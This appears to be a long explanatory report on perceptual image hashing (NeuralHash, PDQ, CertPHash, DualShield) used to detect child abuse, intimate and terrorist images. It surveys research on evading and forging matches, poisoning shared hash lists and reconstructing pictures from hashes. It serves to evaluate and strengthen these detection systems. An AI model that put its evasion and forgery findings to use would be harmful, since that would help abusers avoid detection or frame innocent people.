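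Apple could have caught near misses by listing several codes for each picture. It might have needed to anyway, because the same photo could get slightly different codes on different devices. *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, suggested either making every device produce the same code or listing every variant. Apple did not publish its solution, so the miss rate of the finished system is unknown.

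### When matches come in groups

The one-in-a-trillion calculation treats photos as independent of one another, but the photos people take often aren't. In August 2021 Lewis gave the example of burst shots, in which a phone takes a rapid series of nearly identical pictures. If one happens to match, the rest may match too.

If the same customer's 100,000 photos come in bursts of ten that match or fail together, there are only 10,000 independent chances of a match, but three matching bursts reach the threshold. The probability of reaching it rises from about 1 in 10⁶² to 1 in 6 million. With bursts of 30, one matching burst is enough, and the probability is 1 in 300.

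Those figures are a worst case because NeuralHash often gave different codes to nearly identical portraits. That makes it worse at finding copies, but it would also break up many of these groups. Even so, the account-level claim depends at least as much on how similar a customer's photos are to each other as on the false-match rate for a single photo.

### Making a harmless picture match

On 18 August 2021 a GitHub user called Asuhariet Ygvar published a working copy of NeuralHash taken from Apple's software. Hours later someone produced a collision, two different pictures with the same code, according to reports gathered in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). By early September a website showed pictures of kittens that all had the same code as a picture of a dog. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins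 University, expected the final version to have collisions too.

These white-box demonstrations used ordinary pictures, and there were too few to establish a success rate. A year earlier, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, had measured success rates for nine other perceptual hashes, some based on neural networks and some on simple averages of brightness. With full knowledge of the hash, they could give one public photograph exactly the same code as another in 94% to 100% of attempts, depending on the hash.

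The gradual change that makes evasion possible also helps a forger who has the function, because the forger can check whether a small edit has brought a picture closer to a chosen code. With a good cryptographic hash, the forger would learn nothing from a near miss, so matching a 96-bit code would take about 2^96 guesses. The forger also needs a code from the list to aim for, because almost none of the 2^96 possible codes are on it.

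Apple could not rely on keeping the function or the listed codes secret. The function was on every phone, and Apple had invited researchers to inspect its software and confirm that it did only what Apple said. The listed codes were encrypted, but Educated Guesswork noted that anyone who has a listed abuse image and the function can compute that image's code. The encryption would have kept the codes from a prankster who had none of the images, but not from someone who trades in CSAM.

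An attacker would plant forged pictures in a victim's photo library and wait for Apple to flag the account. If every later check failed, Apple would close the account and report the victim to NCMEC. Even an unsuccessful attack could expose pictures from the victim's library to Apple's reviewers, and a large attack could overwhelm them. The attack would not expose the victim's other photos, because Apple could open only the vouchers for photos that matched. A picture that stayed in a message would not count, because the phone would check only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos.

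### What stood in the forger's way

Requiring 30 matches protects well against accidental matches but poorly against forged ones. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* observed that the probability calculation "doesn't work at all" against an attacker, because someone who can forge one match can forge 30. The published protocol also counted photos with the same code separately, so the attacker might need only one code from the list. The threshold still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to get more than 30 unfamiliar pictures into the victim's library without the victim deleting them.

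The server-side hash was a better defence, if it was secret and worked differently from NeuralHash. A forger could not test pictures against it, and Apple could replace it without updating anyone's phone. But Apple published nothing about how often the two hashes made the same mistakes. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that some collisions forged against one hash also work against another, particularly when the forger attacks a stage of processing that many hashes share. If Apple's two hashes had similar designs, some forgeries might have matched under both. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, doubted that the server-side hash was part of the original plan, because the first documents did not mention it.

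The remaining check was the human reviewers, who would decide only whether the low-resolution copies showed CSAM, so they would reject a picture of a kitten whatever its code. If a forger's picture looked abusive enough to convince a reviewer, it would probably also alarm the victim, who would have to keep it for the attack to work. Human review was therefore the strongest protection against a false report, as long as the reviewers had time to look properly.

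Apple's plan also protected against bad entries on the list, such as a picture altered before listing so that its code matches that of a harmless picture. Under Apple's rule, two organisations in different jurisdictions would have had to list such an entry, and a reviewer checking a match would still have seen only a harmless picture. Critics worried more about governments adding political images. Educated Guesswork argued that the two-jurisdiction rule was weak protection against this, because two governments could agree to list each other's entries. Apple promised to refuse any government request to add such images, and said reviewers would report only CSAM.

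### Evasion took no skill

None of these defences would have caught a listed picture that someone had altered so that it no longer matched. In early tests, Ygvar found that NeuralHash tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation, although Apple had said it was designed to survive cropping. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel review later white-box research in which it was easy to force both missed and false matches.

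According to Educated Guesswork, Apple had no obvious countermeasure, but the design did not really depend on one. Anyone who wanted to avoid the check could turn off iCloud Photos. The system targeted people who stored large collections of known images and made no effort to hide them. PhotoDNA has found many such people, but a low rate of evasion among them would be little evidence of how well the matcher would work against someone trying to evade it.

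### What remains on the devices

Apple postponed the launch in early September 2021 after strong criticism, much of it about surveillance rather than error rates, and cancelled the plan in December 2022. Apple's web page *Expanded Protections for Children*, which has the same title as the 2021 paper, now describes a different feature, introduced in December 2021. This feature uses a classifier on the device to warn children about nudity in pictures they send or receive. It does not compare pictures with a list of known images or report anything to Apple.

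NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, though Apple has not said what it uses the function for. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested a version taken from an iPhone and found that Apple had replaced the files on Macs around the end of 2023, a year after abandoning the plan. The newer version produced 12 false collisions on unblurred faces and more than 1,000 on heavily blurred ones, compared with 270 on heavily blurred faces for the older version.

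## PDQ and the hash lists that platforms share

Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA, and Apple encrypted its list so that phones could not read it. But Facebook, now Meta, released the code of its own image matcher, PDQ, in August 2019. In its announcement, *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), Facebook noted that hashes are easy to share with other companies and non-profits. Sharing works only if everyone computes the same hash for the same picture, so a free, public function suits it well. However, anyone who wants to evade PDQ can also download it and practise against it.

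### From a picture to 256 bits

PDQ converts a picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels (Twenning, Baier and Göbel, 2023, *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning*). It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the small picture as a sum of waves of light and dark. A slow wave might be bright on the left and dark on the right, while a fast one makes narrow stripes. Other waves run down the picture or in both directions at once. The transform gives each wave a number for how strongly it appears in the picture, with a minus sign if the light and dark bands are swapped.

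For a square picture X with k pixels on each side, the result is MXMᵀ, where

Mᵢⱼ = √(2/k) · Λᵢ · cos[(π/k)(j + ½)i],

i and j count from 0, and Λᵢ is 1/√2 for i = 0 and 1 otherwise. A single row of four pixels shows what this does. If their brightnesses are 8, 8, 2 and 2, the transform gives 10, 5.5, 0 and −2.3. The 10 reflects the overall brightness, the 5.5 is the slow wave from bright to dark, and the −2.3 sharpens the edge in the middle. Adding 1 to every pixel changes the 10 to 12 and leaves the other three numbers as they were.

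PDQ drops the first row and column of the result, which include the number for overall brightness, and keeps the next 16 by 16 numbers. These describe the picture's broad shapes, while the rest describe finer detail, which compression and resizing tend to disturb. Finally, PDQ finds the median of the 256 numbers it kept and writes a 1 for each number above it and a 0 for each of the others.

Meta recommends treating two pictures as a match if their codes differ in at most 31 of the 256 positions, according to pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the documentation of an independent version of the software. In practice the limit is 30, because the median normally gives every code 128 ones and 128 zeros, and two such codes always differ in an even number of positions. Meta also recommends discarding codes from nearly featureless pictures, which PDQ identifies with a quality score. In a plain grey picture,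 for example, all the numbers are close to the median, so tiny variations decide the bits.

### Which edits the code survives

McKeown and Buchanan edited 250,000 photographs from Flickr for *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* and measured how far each copy's code moved from the original's. Converted to bits, their averages for PDQ are:

| Edit | Average distance |
|---|---|
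| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 |
| Enlarging by half | 6 |
| Windows thumbnail | 18 |
| Watermark in one corner | 26 |
| Cropping 5% from each side | 83 |
| Adding a black border | 101 |
| Mirroring | 127 |
| None (two unrelated photographs) | 128 |

Compressed and resized copies stay well within the threshold of 31 bits. The distances for watermarked copies varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 13 bits, so many would exceed the threshold.

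Mirroring a picture makes the copy look unrelated to the original in PDQ. Reversing the row of four pixels gives 10, −5.5, 0 and 2.3. Every second number has changed sign, so about half of PDQ's bits flip. The flips are predictable, so software can work out the mirrored code without processing the picture again. PDQ can produce eight codes for each picture, covering mirror images and quarter turns. Checking all eight catches these copies, but it also gives an innocent picture eight chances to match.

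Cropping has no such shortcut. The waves start and end at the picture's edges, so moving those edges puts the contents on different parts of every wave.

The outside tests of PhotoDNA and NeuralHash had to use celebrity portraits and other public photographs. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) had access to real case material from the Australian Federal Police, where two of them worked. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, they tested PDQ on 225,887 images that police had reviewed and classed as child exploitation material, drawn from ten investigations. With a threshold of 30, PDQ matched 99.96% of copies saved in a different format. It missed just over half of the copies with a large opaque logo added. Cropping away less than 5% of a picture or rotating it by more than about five degrees was enough to lose the match.

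Dalins and colleagues suggest treating cropping and rotation as deliberate evasion. That seems to excuse PDQ's missed matches too readily, since people also crop pictures to fit a screen or cut out a caption.

They also tested Facebook's companion matcher for video on 3,366 files. It recognised every copy with a reduced bitrate but missed many copies with a five-second title screen added at the start. This is a serious weakness for terrorist footage, because people reposted the material from the Christchurch attack in March 2019 on a huge scale, with small changes that defeated cryptographic hashes.

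Invisible watermarks, which some AI companies add to the pictures their models make, can also change a picture's code. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested the ISCC image code, an international standard that uses the same transform as PDQ on a smaller picture. Adding a watermark moved the codes of 62.0% of images past the match threshold. The figure for PDQ may be quite different, but if a model edits a listed picture and then watermarks the result, the watermark alone might prevent a match.

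### Two shared lists

StopNCII is a list of hashes of intimate images, submitted by the people in them (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images). The person's own device computes the hash, and the picture never leaves it. Participating platforms compare the hashes of uploads with the list. Someone who fears that a former partner will post a picture can therefore act before it appears, without showing it to a stranger.

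NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for pictures of people under 18. Hawkes and colleagues inspected its web page and found that the service uses PDQ. Take It Down received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes in 2023.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, hosts a list of terrorist images and videos, with entries supplied by companies. Facebook removes and hashes the terrorist propaganda it finds, then shares the hashes with other companies through GIFCT. Jain and colleagues cite a 2020 GIFCT report that put the list at about 250,000 entries.

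According to Ofcom, operators of shared lists commonly let many organisations search them but only a few trusted ones edit them. StopNCII cannot work this way, because it has to take hashes from the people in the pictures, who are the ones who know about them. Nobody else sees a picture before its hash goes on the list, so nobody can check that it is intimate or that the submitter is the person shown.

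A company that adds a hash to GIFCT's list has at least seen the content, but companies may disagree about what counts as terrorism, and Ofcom notes that no definition is recognised worldwide. Context can also matter, but a still from a propaganda video has the same hash in a news report as on a recruiter's page.

Neither kind of list can find a model trained to produce new intimate images of a particular person. Platforms have no equivalent method for detecting such models, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026). Even testing a suspect model by generating samples could create more images of the victim.

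### What one wrong entry does

If someone adds a popular news photograph to a shared hash list by mistake, PDQ will match nearly every copy. If ten platforms use the list and each receives 1,000 copies a day, the entry will produce about 10,000 wrong flags a day.

Sharing a list can also spread mistakes between platforms. A picture that one platform adds in error can be blocked on all of them, unless each platform reviews its matches before acting on them. If the platforms kept separate lists, the picture could still appear on the others.

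A reviewer is most likely to discover a bad entry when it flags an innocent picture. The reviewer can restore the post, but that corrects only one decision on one platform. The other platforms will keep flagging copies until somebody deletes the entry and they all update their lists.

A moderator can see that a news photograph is not an intimate image, but can't tell by looking at an intimate picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication. Keeping the originals would make hash-list entries easier to check, but it would defeat the purpose of StopNCII, which people use so that they don't have to hand over their pictures.

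Someone could also add a wrong entry on purpose. If a list accepts hashes without anyone checking the images behind them, an attacker can submit the hash of an innocent picture and doesn't need to forge a match. Ofcom illustrates the risk of inappropriate entries with a BBC report that OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, had been accused of conspiring to blacklist its rivals. The accusation does not establish that anyone misused a list.

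An intruder could instead delete entries, a risk that *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) also includes. Deletions would be harder to notice because a missing entry produces no flags or complaints.

### Evasion in more than 99.9% of attempts

Jain and colleagues at Imperial College London tested how easily an attacker could change a listed picture to avoid a match under five hash functions: PDQ, two versions of the older pHash, and the simpler aHash and dHash. The black-box attacker tried to keep the changes small and could compute as many hashes as needed.

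The researchers attacked 1,000 public photographs that contained no faces and repeated the experiment ten times. All 10,000 attempts succeeded against PDQ and three of the other functions, while one attempt failed against aHash.

Evading PDQ required the most visible changes. At the loosest threshold in the study, 73.4% of pictures evaded it with a change the researchers considered imperceptible, compared with 100% for one version of pHash. But the study tested PDQ at thresholds of 70, 85 and 90 bits, all much looser than Meta's threshold of 31. Any change that alters more than 70 bits of a picture's hash also evades PDQ at Meta's threshold, where smaller changes should be enough.

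For hashes like PDQ, the researchers also worked out how small the change could be in theory. Before any rounding to bits, the transform multiplies the picture by a fixed matrix A, and for any change δ to the picture,

‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

The output can never move further than the picture did, so to move it by a distance T, an attacker has to change the picture by at least T. Some changes of exactly that size are enough. The threshold therefore forces a minimum amount of damage to the picture, but that minimum is small. For the version of pHash that skips the rounding, the loosest threshold was 1.6 on a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Spread over the picture, that is 1.6/32, or about 5% of the brightness range per pixel.

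### Why not loosen the threshold?

A looser threshold forces the attacker to damage the picture more, but it also catches more harmless pictures. Jain and colleagues estimated how many, using a list of 100,000 pictures and the 4.5 billion pictures shared on WhatsApp each day in 2017.

| PDQ threshold | Innocent pictures flagged | False flags per day |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.02% | about 1 million |
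| 85 | 3% | about 130 million |
| 90 | 36% | about 1.6 billion |

The number rises so fast because the distances between the codes of unrelated pictures form a bell curve around 128 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8. A threshold of 90 is still far out on the tail, so only about one unrelated pair in 230,000 matches. But the matcher compares every upload with 100,000 entries, so more than a third of innocent pictures match at least one.

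These figures don't apply to PDQ at a threshold of 31 bits, which is 12 standard deviations below the average distance. If the bits were independent coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would match at that threshold about once in 10³⁷ comparisons. Hashes of real pictures don't fully fit that assumption. Among about 50 million pairs of Flickr photographs, McKeown and Buchanan found at least one pair only 10 bits apart, but they had removed only exact duplicates, so it may have been two copies of the same photograph.

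Choosing a threshold is difficult even when nobody is trying to evade the matcher. In McKeown and Buchanan's test, half of the cropped copies had hashes that differed from those of their originals by more than 84 bits. A platform would need a threshold of about 84 to catch the other half, and at 85 it would wrongly flag about 3% of everything its users send. No usable threshold would catch mirrored copies.

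Loosening the threshold can also make the matcher look better than it is. With 500,000 pictures on the list and a threshold of 90, PDQ missed only 23.4% of the attacked pictures. But many of those it caught no longer matched their own originals and only matched some other entry by chance, as a large share of harmless pictures would.

Jain and colleagues also considered adding the altered pictures to the list. They made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures and found that versions of the same picture were about the threshold distance apart, so listing one version would do little to catch another.

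### A study that found PDQ robust

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reached a very different conclusion. They argued that earlier researchers had given attackers unrealistic freedom, and that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash hold up well under realistic limits. Their black-box attacker could compute about 5,000 hashes per picture and make only small changes. They tested several methods on 100 public photographs, and the best results were:

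| Hash function | Evasion | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 92% | 0% |
| NeuralHash | 28% | 0% |
| PDQ | 1% | 0% |

The result for PhotoDNA does not fit well with the paper's overall conclusion. For PDQ, the paper's results differ sharply from those of the Imperial College study, largely because the two studies let the attacker compute different numbers of hashes. Jain and colleagues, at Imperial, allowed up to 8 million per picture, 1,600 times as many as Madden and colleagues did, although most pictures needed far fewer. Madden and colleagues explain that small changes to a picture flip bits of its hash somewhat at random, so an attacker with few tries cannot tell reliably which changes help. More tries average out the randomness.

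The tighter limit is more realistic for a function that runs only on a company's servers than for PDQ, which an attacker can run unobserved. In the Australian test, an ordinary laptop usually took less than a tenth of a second to compute a PDQ hash, so an attacker could compute a few hundred thousand within hours. The researchers set the limit of 5,000 partly because their software was slow, which restricted how many hashes they could compute.

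They also counted an attack as successful only if it changed at least 30% of the hash's bits, which is 77 bits for PDQ. A picture whose hash differed from the original's by 40 bits would evade PDQ at Meta's threshold of 31, but it counted as a failure in this study. The evasion rate at Meta's threshold must therefore be at least the 1% found in the study, and is probably much higher.

The spoofing result is more reassuring. The attacker had to bring a picture's code within 10% of a chosen code, or about 25 bits for PDQ, which is close to what a real matcher would require. Madden and colleagues cite earlier work that spoofed PDQ in every attempt with about 600,000 hashes, but that attack changed the pictures much more and counted codes up to 30% apart as matches, which Meta's threshold would reject. Neither result covers an attacker with white-box access, which anyone can get by reading PDQ's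 published source code.

### Can a hash give away the picture?

Take It Down has told its users that nobody can recreate an image from its hash. Hawkes and colleagues reconstructed portraits from hashes and wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 to say that their results contradicted this claim, but received no reply. They had trained their model on only 1,000 celebrity portraits, for 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. They expect more computing power to produce closer likenesses.

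The researchers hashed each reconstruction and counted how many bits matched the original's hash, and the agreement was modest given how striking the portraits look. Portraits rebuilt from PDQ codes matched the originals on 54.8% of PDQ bits on average and 69.5% in the best case, compared with about 50% for two unrelated pictures. Comparing these portraits using other hash functions gave higher agreement, up to 65.6% on average, but any two celebrity portraits have a similar layout and would probably agree on more than half their bits anyway.

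Madden and colleagues trained a different model and had much less success. It failed on a varied collection of animals and vehicles, even after they simplified the pictures to black and white. It partly worked for handwritten digits and celebrity faces, but only from PhotoDNA's longer codes, and nobody could have recognised a person from the results. They concluded that the codes protect privacy well enough. They thought the model had mostly learned what a typical digit or portrait looks like.

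The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A 256-bit hash cannot hold a whole picture, so the model has to fill in the rest from its training examples. It can recover rough features when the pictures are alike, but little when they vary. Neither study tested intimate images, but many of those probably share a few poses, which would make them more like portraits than a mixed collection. A rough outline with the right hair, which might not identify a stranger, could be enough for someone who already suspects who is in the picture.

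An abuser who has the picture can compute its PDQ hash and look for it in a leaked copy of the list, without reconstructing anything. If he found it there, he would know that the victim had reported the picture.

Hawkes and colleagues advise people to submit a picture only if it is already online or they have serious reason to expect it to appear soon. The drawback is that the service is most useful before a picture appears, and victims often can't tell whether someone will carry out a threat.

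The researchers would prefer to protect the list with private set intersection, a family of cryptographic methods that includes Apple's protocol. A platform would learn only which submitted hashes matched pictures it already had. But the basic version finds only identical hashes. In McKeown and Buchanan's test, 23% of compressed copies and fewer than 2% of enlarged ones had the same PDQ hash as the original. To keep PDQ's tolerance for ordinary edits, the service would need a protocol that can also match similar hashes, such as one that Twenning and colleagues credit to Kulshrestha and Mayer.

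## Hashes built to resist deliberate changes

Neither a looser threshold nor a longer list is a practical remedy for evasion, so some researchers have tried to build matchers that small changes to a picture cannot affect much. CertPHash, from 2025, is a new hash function trained to resist such changes. DualShield, from August 2026, keeps existing neural hashes but changes both the pictures and how a service compares the hashes.

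Researchers can support a claim that a matcher is robust by attacking it and counting how often they fail, or by proving that no change below a certain size will work. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that many defences that had passed tests later fell to stronger attacks. *DINOHash*, a neural hash for recognising AI-generated images, was trained on attacked pictures to make it resilient. In *Double Down on Defense*, which introduces DualShield, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) later evaded DINOHash in every white-box attempt, although they allowed fairly large changes. A proof also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, provided they make the kind of change the proof describes.

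### CertPHash: training a hash so that proofs work

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to reproduce the codes that PhotoDNA or PDQ would give a picture. They wanted to prove, for each picture, that the code stays within the match threshold even if an attacker changes every colour value by up to, say, 8 out of 255.

Nobody can try all such changes, so the proof tracks the range of possible values through the network. In a toy example from the paper, the input is between −1 and 2. The first layer multiplies it by 2, giving −2 to 4, and the network replaces negative results with 0, leaving 0 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives 0 to 12, and then multiplying by 4 gives 0 to 48. No input between −1 and 2 can therefore produce an output outside the range 0 to 48.

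In a real network the ranges widen at every layer, because the method assumes that all the worst cases happen together. With ordinary training they end up too wide to prove anything. Yang and colleagues therefore made the width of the ranges part of what the network learns to reduce. Training minimises

L = L_evasion + λ·L_collision + μ·L_function.

The first term is an upper limit on how far an attacked picture's code can move from the correct one. The second penalises pairs of different pictures whose codes could come within the threshold of each other, and the third keeps the ranges stable early in training. The weights λ and μ set the balance between the three terms.

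The main test used 10,000 public photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and a network trained on PhotoDNA codes. The middle columns of the table give the share of photographs for which Yang and colleagues could prove that no change of the stated size evades a match. For the last column, they ran a white-box attack with changes of roughly 8 to 10 levels.

| Training | Proved, 2 levels | Proved, 4 levels | Proved, 8 levels | Evaded in the attack |
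|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| On attacked pictures | 97.4% | 40.7% | 0.01% | 68.8% |
| CertPHash, for 1 level | 100% | 93.9% | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| CertPHash, for 8 levels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |

Pictures without a proof can still survive an attack. The network trained on attacked pictures had proofs for almost none of its pictures at 8 levels, yet nearly a third survived the attack.

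The loose thresholds make these guarantees easier to reach. For PhotoDNA codes, Yang and colleagues added up the differences between two codes' 144 numbers and allowed a total of 1,800, an average of 12.5 per number. That accepts every pair within Steinebach's stricter distance of 150, and some pairs well outside it. For PDQ, they allowed 90 differing bits. At that setting, Jain and colleagues expected matching against a list of 100,000 pictures to flag 36% of innocent uploads.

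The guarantee against spoofing is much narrower. The paper's summary lists a 95% "no-collision" rate beside the 100% for evasion, but tested it only on handwritten digits with a four-layer network, because the proof method could not handle anything larger. For photographs, the paper reports only attack results. Yang and colleagues tried to make celebrity portraits match a set of 6,000 explicit pictures. They never succeeded with changes of up to 8 levels, but at 32 levels they succeeded with 21% of the portraits.

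### What CertPHash gives up

CertPHash resists deliberate changes without getting worse at matching ordinary edited copies, according to its developers' tests. The developers scored each hash by how reliably it ranked an altered copy as closer to the original than an unrelated picture, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. CertPHash averaged 0.98 over 16 kinds of edit, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash. Much of its lead probably comes from its training, which included cropped, rotated and recoloured pictures.

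The 0.98 is for the version trained to resist changes of one level, not the version with the perfect record at 8 levels. The versions trained to resist larger changes produced slightly more false matches. It is also hard to tell from a ranking score how many false matches a large service would get.

The PDQ version of CertPHash did less well in outside tests. *RD-PHash* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues) scored how evenly each hash bit split between 0 and 1 across 1,000 public photographs, from 0 for a bit that never varied to 1 for an even split. Ordinary PDQ averaged 1.00, while two versions of CertPHash averaged 0.50 and 0.43. A bit scores 0.50 if it takes its rarer value in only 11% of pictures, so unrelated pictures agree on most of their CertPHash bits. CertPHash also handled changes in brightness and contrast worse than PDQ did, and black-box attacks flipped almost as many of its bits as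 PDQ's.

Sun and colleagues found that, with a threshold of a fifth of the code (about 51 bits), the PDQ version of CertPHash matched all 2,000 pairs of unrelated photographs. The PhotoDNA version matched 5.9% of them. At that rate, an innocent picture would match about 59 entries in a catalog of 1,000.

These tests are not fully independent, because the two groups share several members and each paper offers a rival defence. Yang and colleagues had reported their own PDQ results for handwritten digits, not photographs, so the failure may be specific to the version that Sun and colleagues used. But it still illustrates a general weakness of such proofs. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that gives the same answer to everything. No change to an input can alter that answer, so the classifier gets a certificate for every input even though it is useless.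 In the same way, a matcher that flags every picture is useless but impossible to evade.

The computing requirements are modest. Training on photographs took about six hours on one data-centre graphics card, five times as long as ordinary training, and computing a code afterwards takes no more computation than with any network of the same size. For an existing service, rebuilding its catalog would be a greater burden than the computing.

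Jiang and colleagues prefer to repair PDQ itself. Most of the 256 numbers that determine its bits lie close to the median, which is the cut-off, so a slight change to the picture can flip those bits. They first mix the numbers with a fixed random rotation, which moves most of them further from the cut-off. This takes fewer than ten lines of code. In tests on 400 pictures, half of them AI-generated, it reduced the number of flipped bits by up to 71%, though the improvement has not been proved.

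### DualShield: a vote over noisy comparisons

DualShield works with existing hash functions. When someone uploads a picture, the service adds random noise to both the upload and the reference picture, then compares their hashes. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and uses the majority result. Cohen and colleagues developed the mathematics, called randomized smoothing, for image classifiers, and Sun and colleagues applied it to deciding whether two pictures match.

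The vote is hard to overturn because a small change to the upload barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. Most of the copies that matched before could equally well have come from the new cloud. Suppose a share p of the noisy comparisons match, and the noise has standard deviation σ. If an attacker makes a change δ of size ‖δ‖, the share that still match is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The attacker wins only when the share drops to one half. That cannot happen while ‖δ‖ is smaller than

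R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

which is the certified radius. DualShield uses σ = 0.1 on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. If 99% of comparisons match, then R = 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233. A change of size 0.1 would leave at least 91% of them matching, and a change of size 0.2 at least 63%.

The service can only estimate p, so it uses a cautious lower limit, and each certificate has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Estimating p from a limited number of comparisons also caps the radius. DualShield runs 100 comparisons to find the majority and 5,000 more to estimate p. If all 5,000 match, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/5000), or 0.9986, and R is 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes in the study have an average radius of exactly 0.2993. The reported radius of "approximately 0.3" is therefore the most these settings allow, and it is little help in judging which hash is sturdier. With twenty times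 as many comparisons, the cap would rise only to about 0.38.

### How small a radius of 0.3 is

The size of a change is the L2 distance between the original and altered pictures, computed over all colour values. Sun and colleagues used colour pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, which have 786,432 values each. A change of size 0.3 spread evenly over them alters each value by 0.3/√786,432, or about 0.00034, which is less than a tenth of one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

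Image files store values as whole levels, so a real attacker would have to concentrate the change in a small share of the values. Within the radius, the attacker could alter about 5,850 values by one level each, which is less than 1% of the picture, or a single value by 76 levels. Rounding a resized picture to whole grey levels typically moves it by about 1.0, more than three times the radius.

CertPHash's proofs cover much larger changes when these are spread over the whole picture. They let every value move by up to 8 levels at once, though on much smaller pictures. Neither paper proves anything about cropping, rotation or mirroring, which look minor to a person but replace most of the values in the picture. Redrawing a picture with an image model also replaces most of its values, and Sun and colleagues did not test it. Cullen and colleagues warn that users may mistake certificates with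 such gaps for complete protection. A certified decision can also be wrong. If an attacker has already pushed a listed picture well past the threshold, the vote can certify "no match".

### Hardening the reference picture

DualShield's test results are more useful than its proof, and they depend heavily on its second part, in which the publisher adjusts a picture before posting it so that altered copies will match it by a wider margin. Software makes small changes over 200 rounds, checking simulated attacks and noisy copies in each round and keeping every pixel value within 16 grey levels of the original. The publisher releases only this hardened version, so an attacker has to start from a picture that is further from the point where matching fails.

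*Active Image Indexing* (2022) had used the same idea to help search engines find edited copies. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), searches using this method returned the right original first 40% more often. The method was designed for ordinary edits rather than the deliberate attacks that Sun and colleagues addressed.

They tested eight neural hashes, including NeuralHash and the two versions of CertPHash, on 100 pictures from each of three public sets. Two sets hold photographs, and the third holds outputs of the image model Stable Diffusion. None of the pictures were real user uploads. The attacker's goal was always evasion. Averaged over three limits on the size of the change, white-box success fell from 98.6% to 11.8%, and black-box success from 20.6% to 1.3%. The averages for each limit show where the protection gives way:

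| Limit on the change | Typical change per value | White-box, no defence | White-box, vote only | White-box, vote and hardening | Black-box, no defence | Black-box, vote and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 levels | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 0% |
| 90 | 26 levels | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% | 17.2% | 0% |
| 180 | 52 levels | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% | 33.5% | 3.9% |

Even the smallest limit is more than 130 times the certified radius, so nearly all of this protection has been tested but not proved. The largest changes badly damage the picture, as Sun and colleagues point out, but someone trading abuse images may accept a noisy copy. At the largest limit, attackers evaded one hash, SimDINO, in 98.3% of attempts and another, HybridHash, in 3%.

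The two CertPHash versions make DualShield's averages look better, because attackers never evaded either version with DualShield in place, and one of them matches everything. Without those two versions, DualShield still cuts white-box success from 100% to 15.8% and black-box success from 27.5% to 1.7%.

The black-box figures need more caution because the attacker could make at most 1,500 queries per picture, far fewer than Jain and colleagues allowed in their attack on PDQ. Most of these attempts failed even against undefended hashes, so an attacker with more queries would probably do better. Sun and colleagues leave stronger attacks and spoofing to future work. No independent test of DualShield appears to have come out yet.

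### Side effects and computing cost

Hardening can make a hash worse at matching copies with ordinary edits. For SSCD, a network built to find copied images, hardening with DualShield cut the success rate of white-box attacks from 100% to 3.3%. But the share of lightly cropped copies (90% of each side kept) that escaped a match rose from 2% to 79%, and the share for copies rotated by about two degrees rose from 1% to 69%. Anyone with a phone can make these edits, so DualShield makes SSCD easier for unskilled people to evade. After hardening, NeuralHash missed 27% of lightly cropped copies, up from none. Most of the other hashes lost less, and none missed any lightly compressed copies.

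Six of the eight hashes produced almost no false matches, with or without the defence. But the test covered only 2,000 pairs, and finding no false matches in that many is compatible with a rate of 1 in 670. At that rate, an innocent picture would falsely match about 150 entries in a catalog of 100,000.

Sun and colleagues call the hardening imperceptible, which their measurements support for some hashes but not others. On a standard measure of visual similarity, where identical pictures score 1, hardened pictures scored 0.99 for the PDQ version of CertPHash and about 0.63 for ViT2Hash. Pictures attacked at the smallest limit also scored about 0.62. The publisher can harden pictures less strongly, but this weakens the protection.

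The paper gives no running times. Each certified decision needs 5,100 comparisons, which means 10,200 hashes. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of one photograph through a network in 110 seconds on a single graphics card. At that speed, one DualShield decision would take about 11 seconds. A service that wanted only the vote, without a certificate, could use far fewer comparisons. Cohen and colleagues classified a picture from 100 noisy copies in 0.15 seconds. At that speed, a billion uploads a day would still need about 1,700 such cards, even if each upload were compared with only one reference picture. A real service would first have to narrow the catalog to a few candidates, and an attacker could try to evade that search.

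### Who could use it

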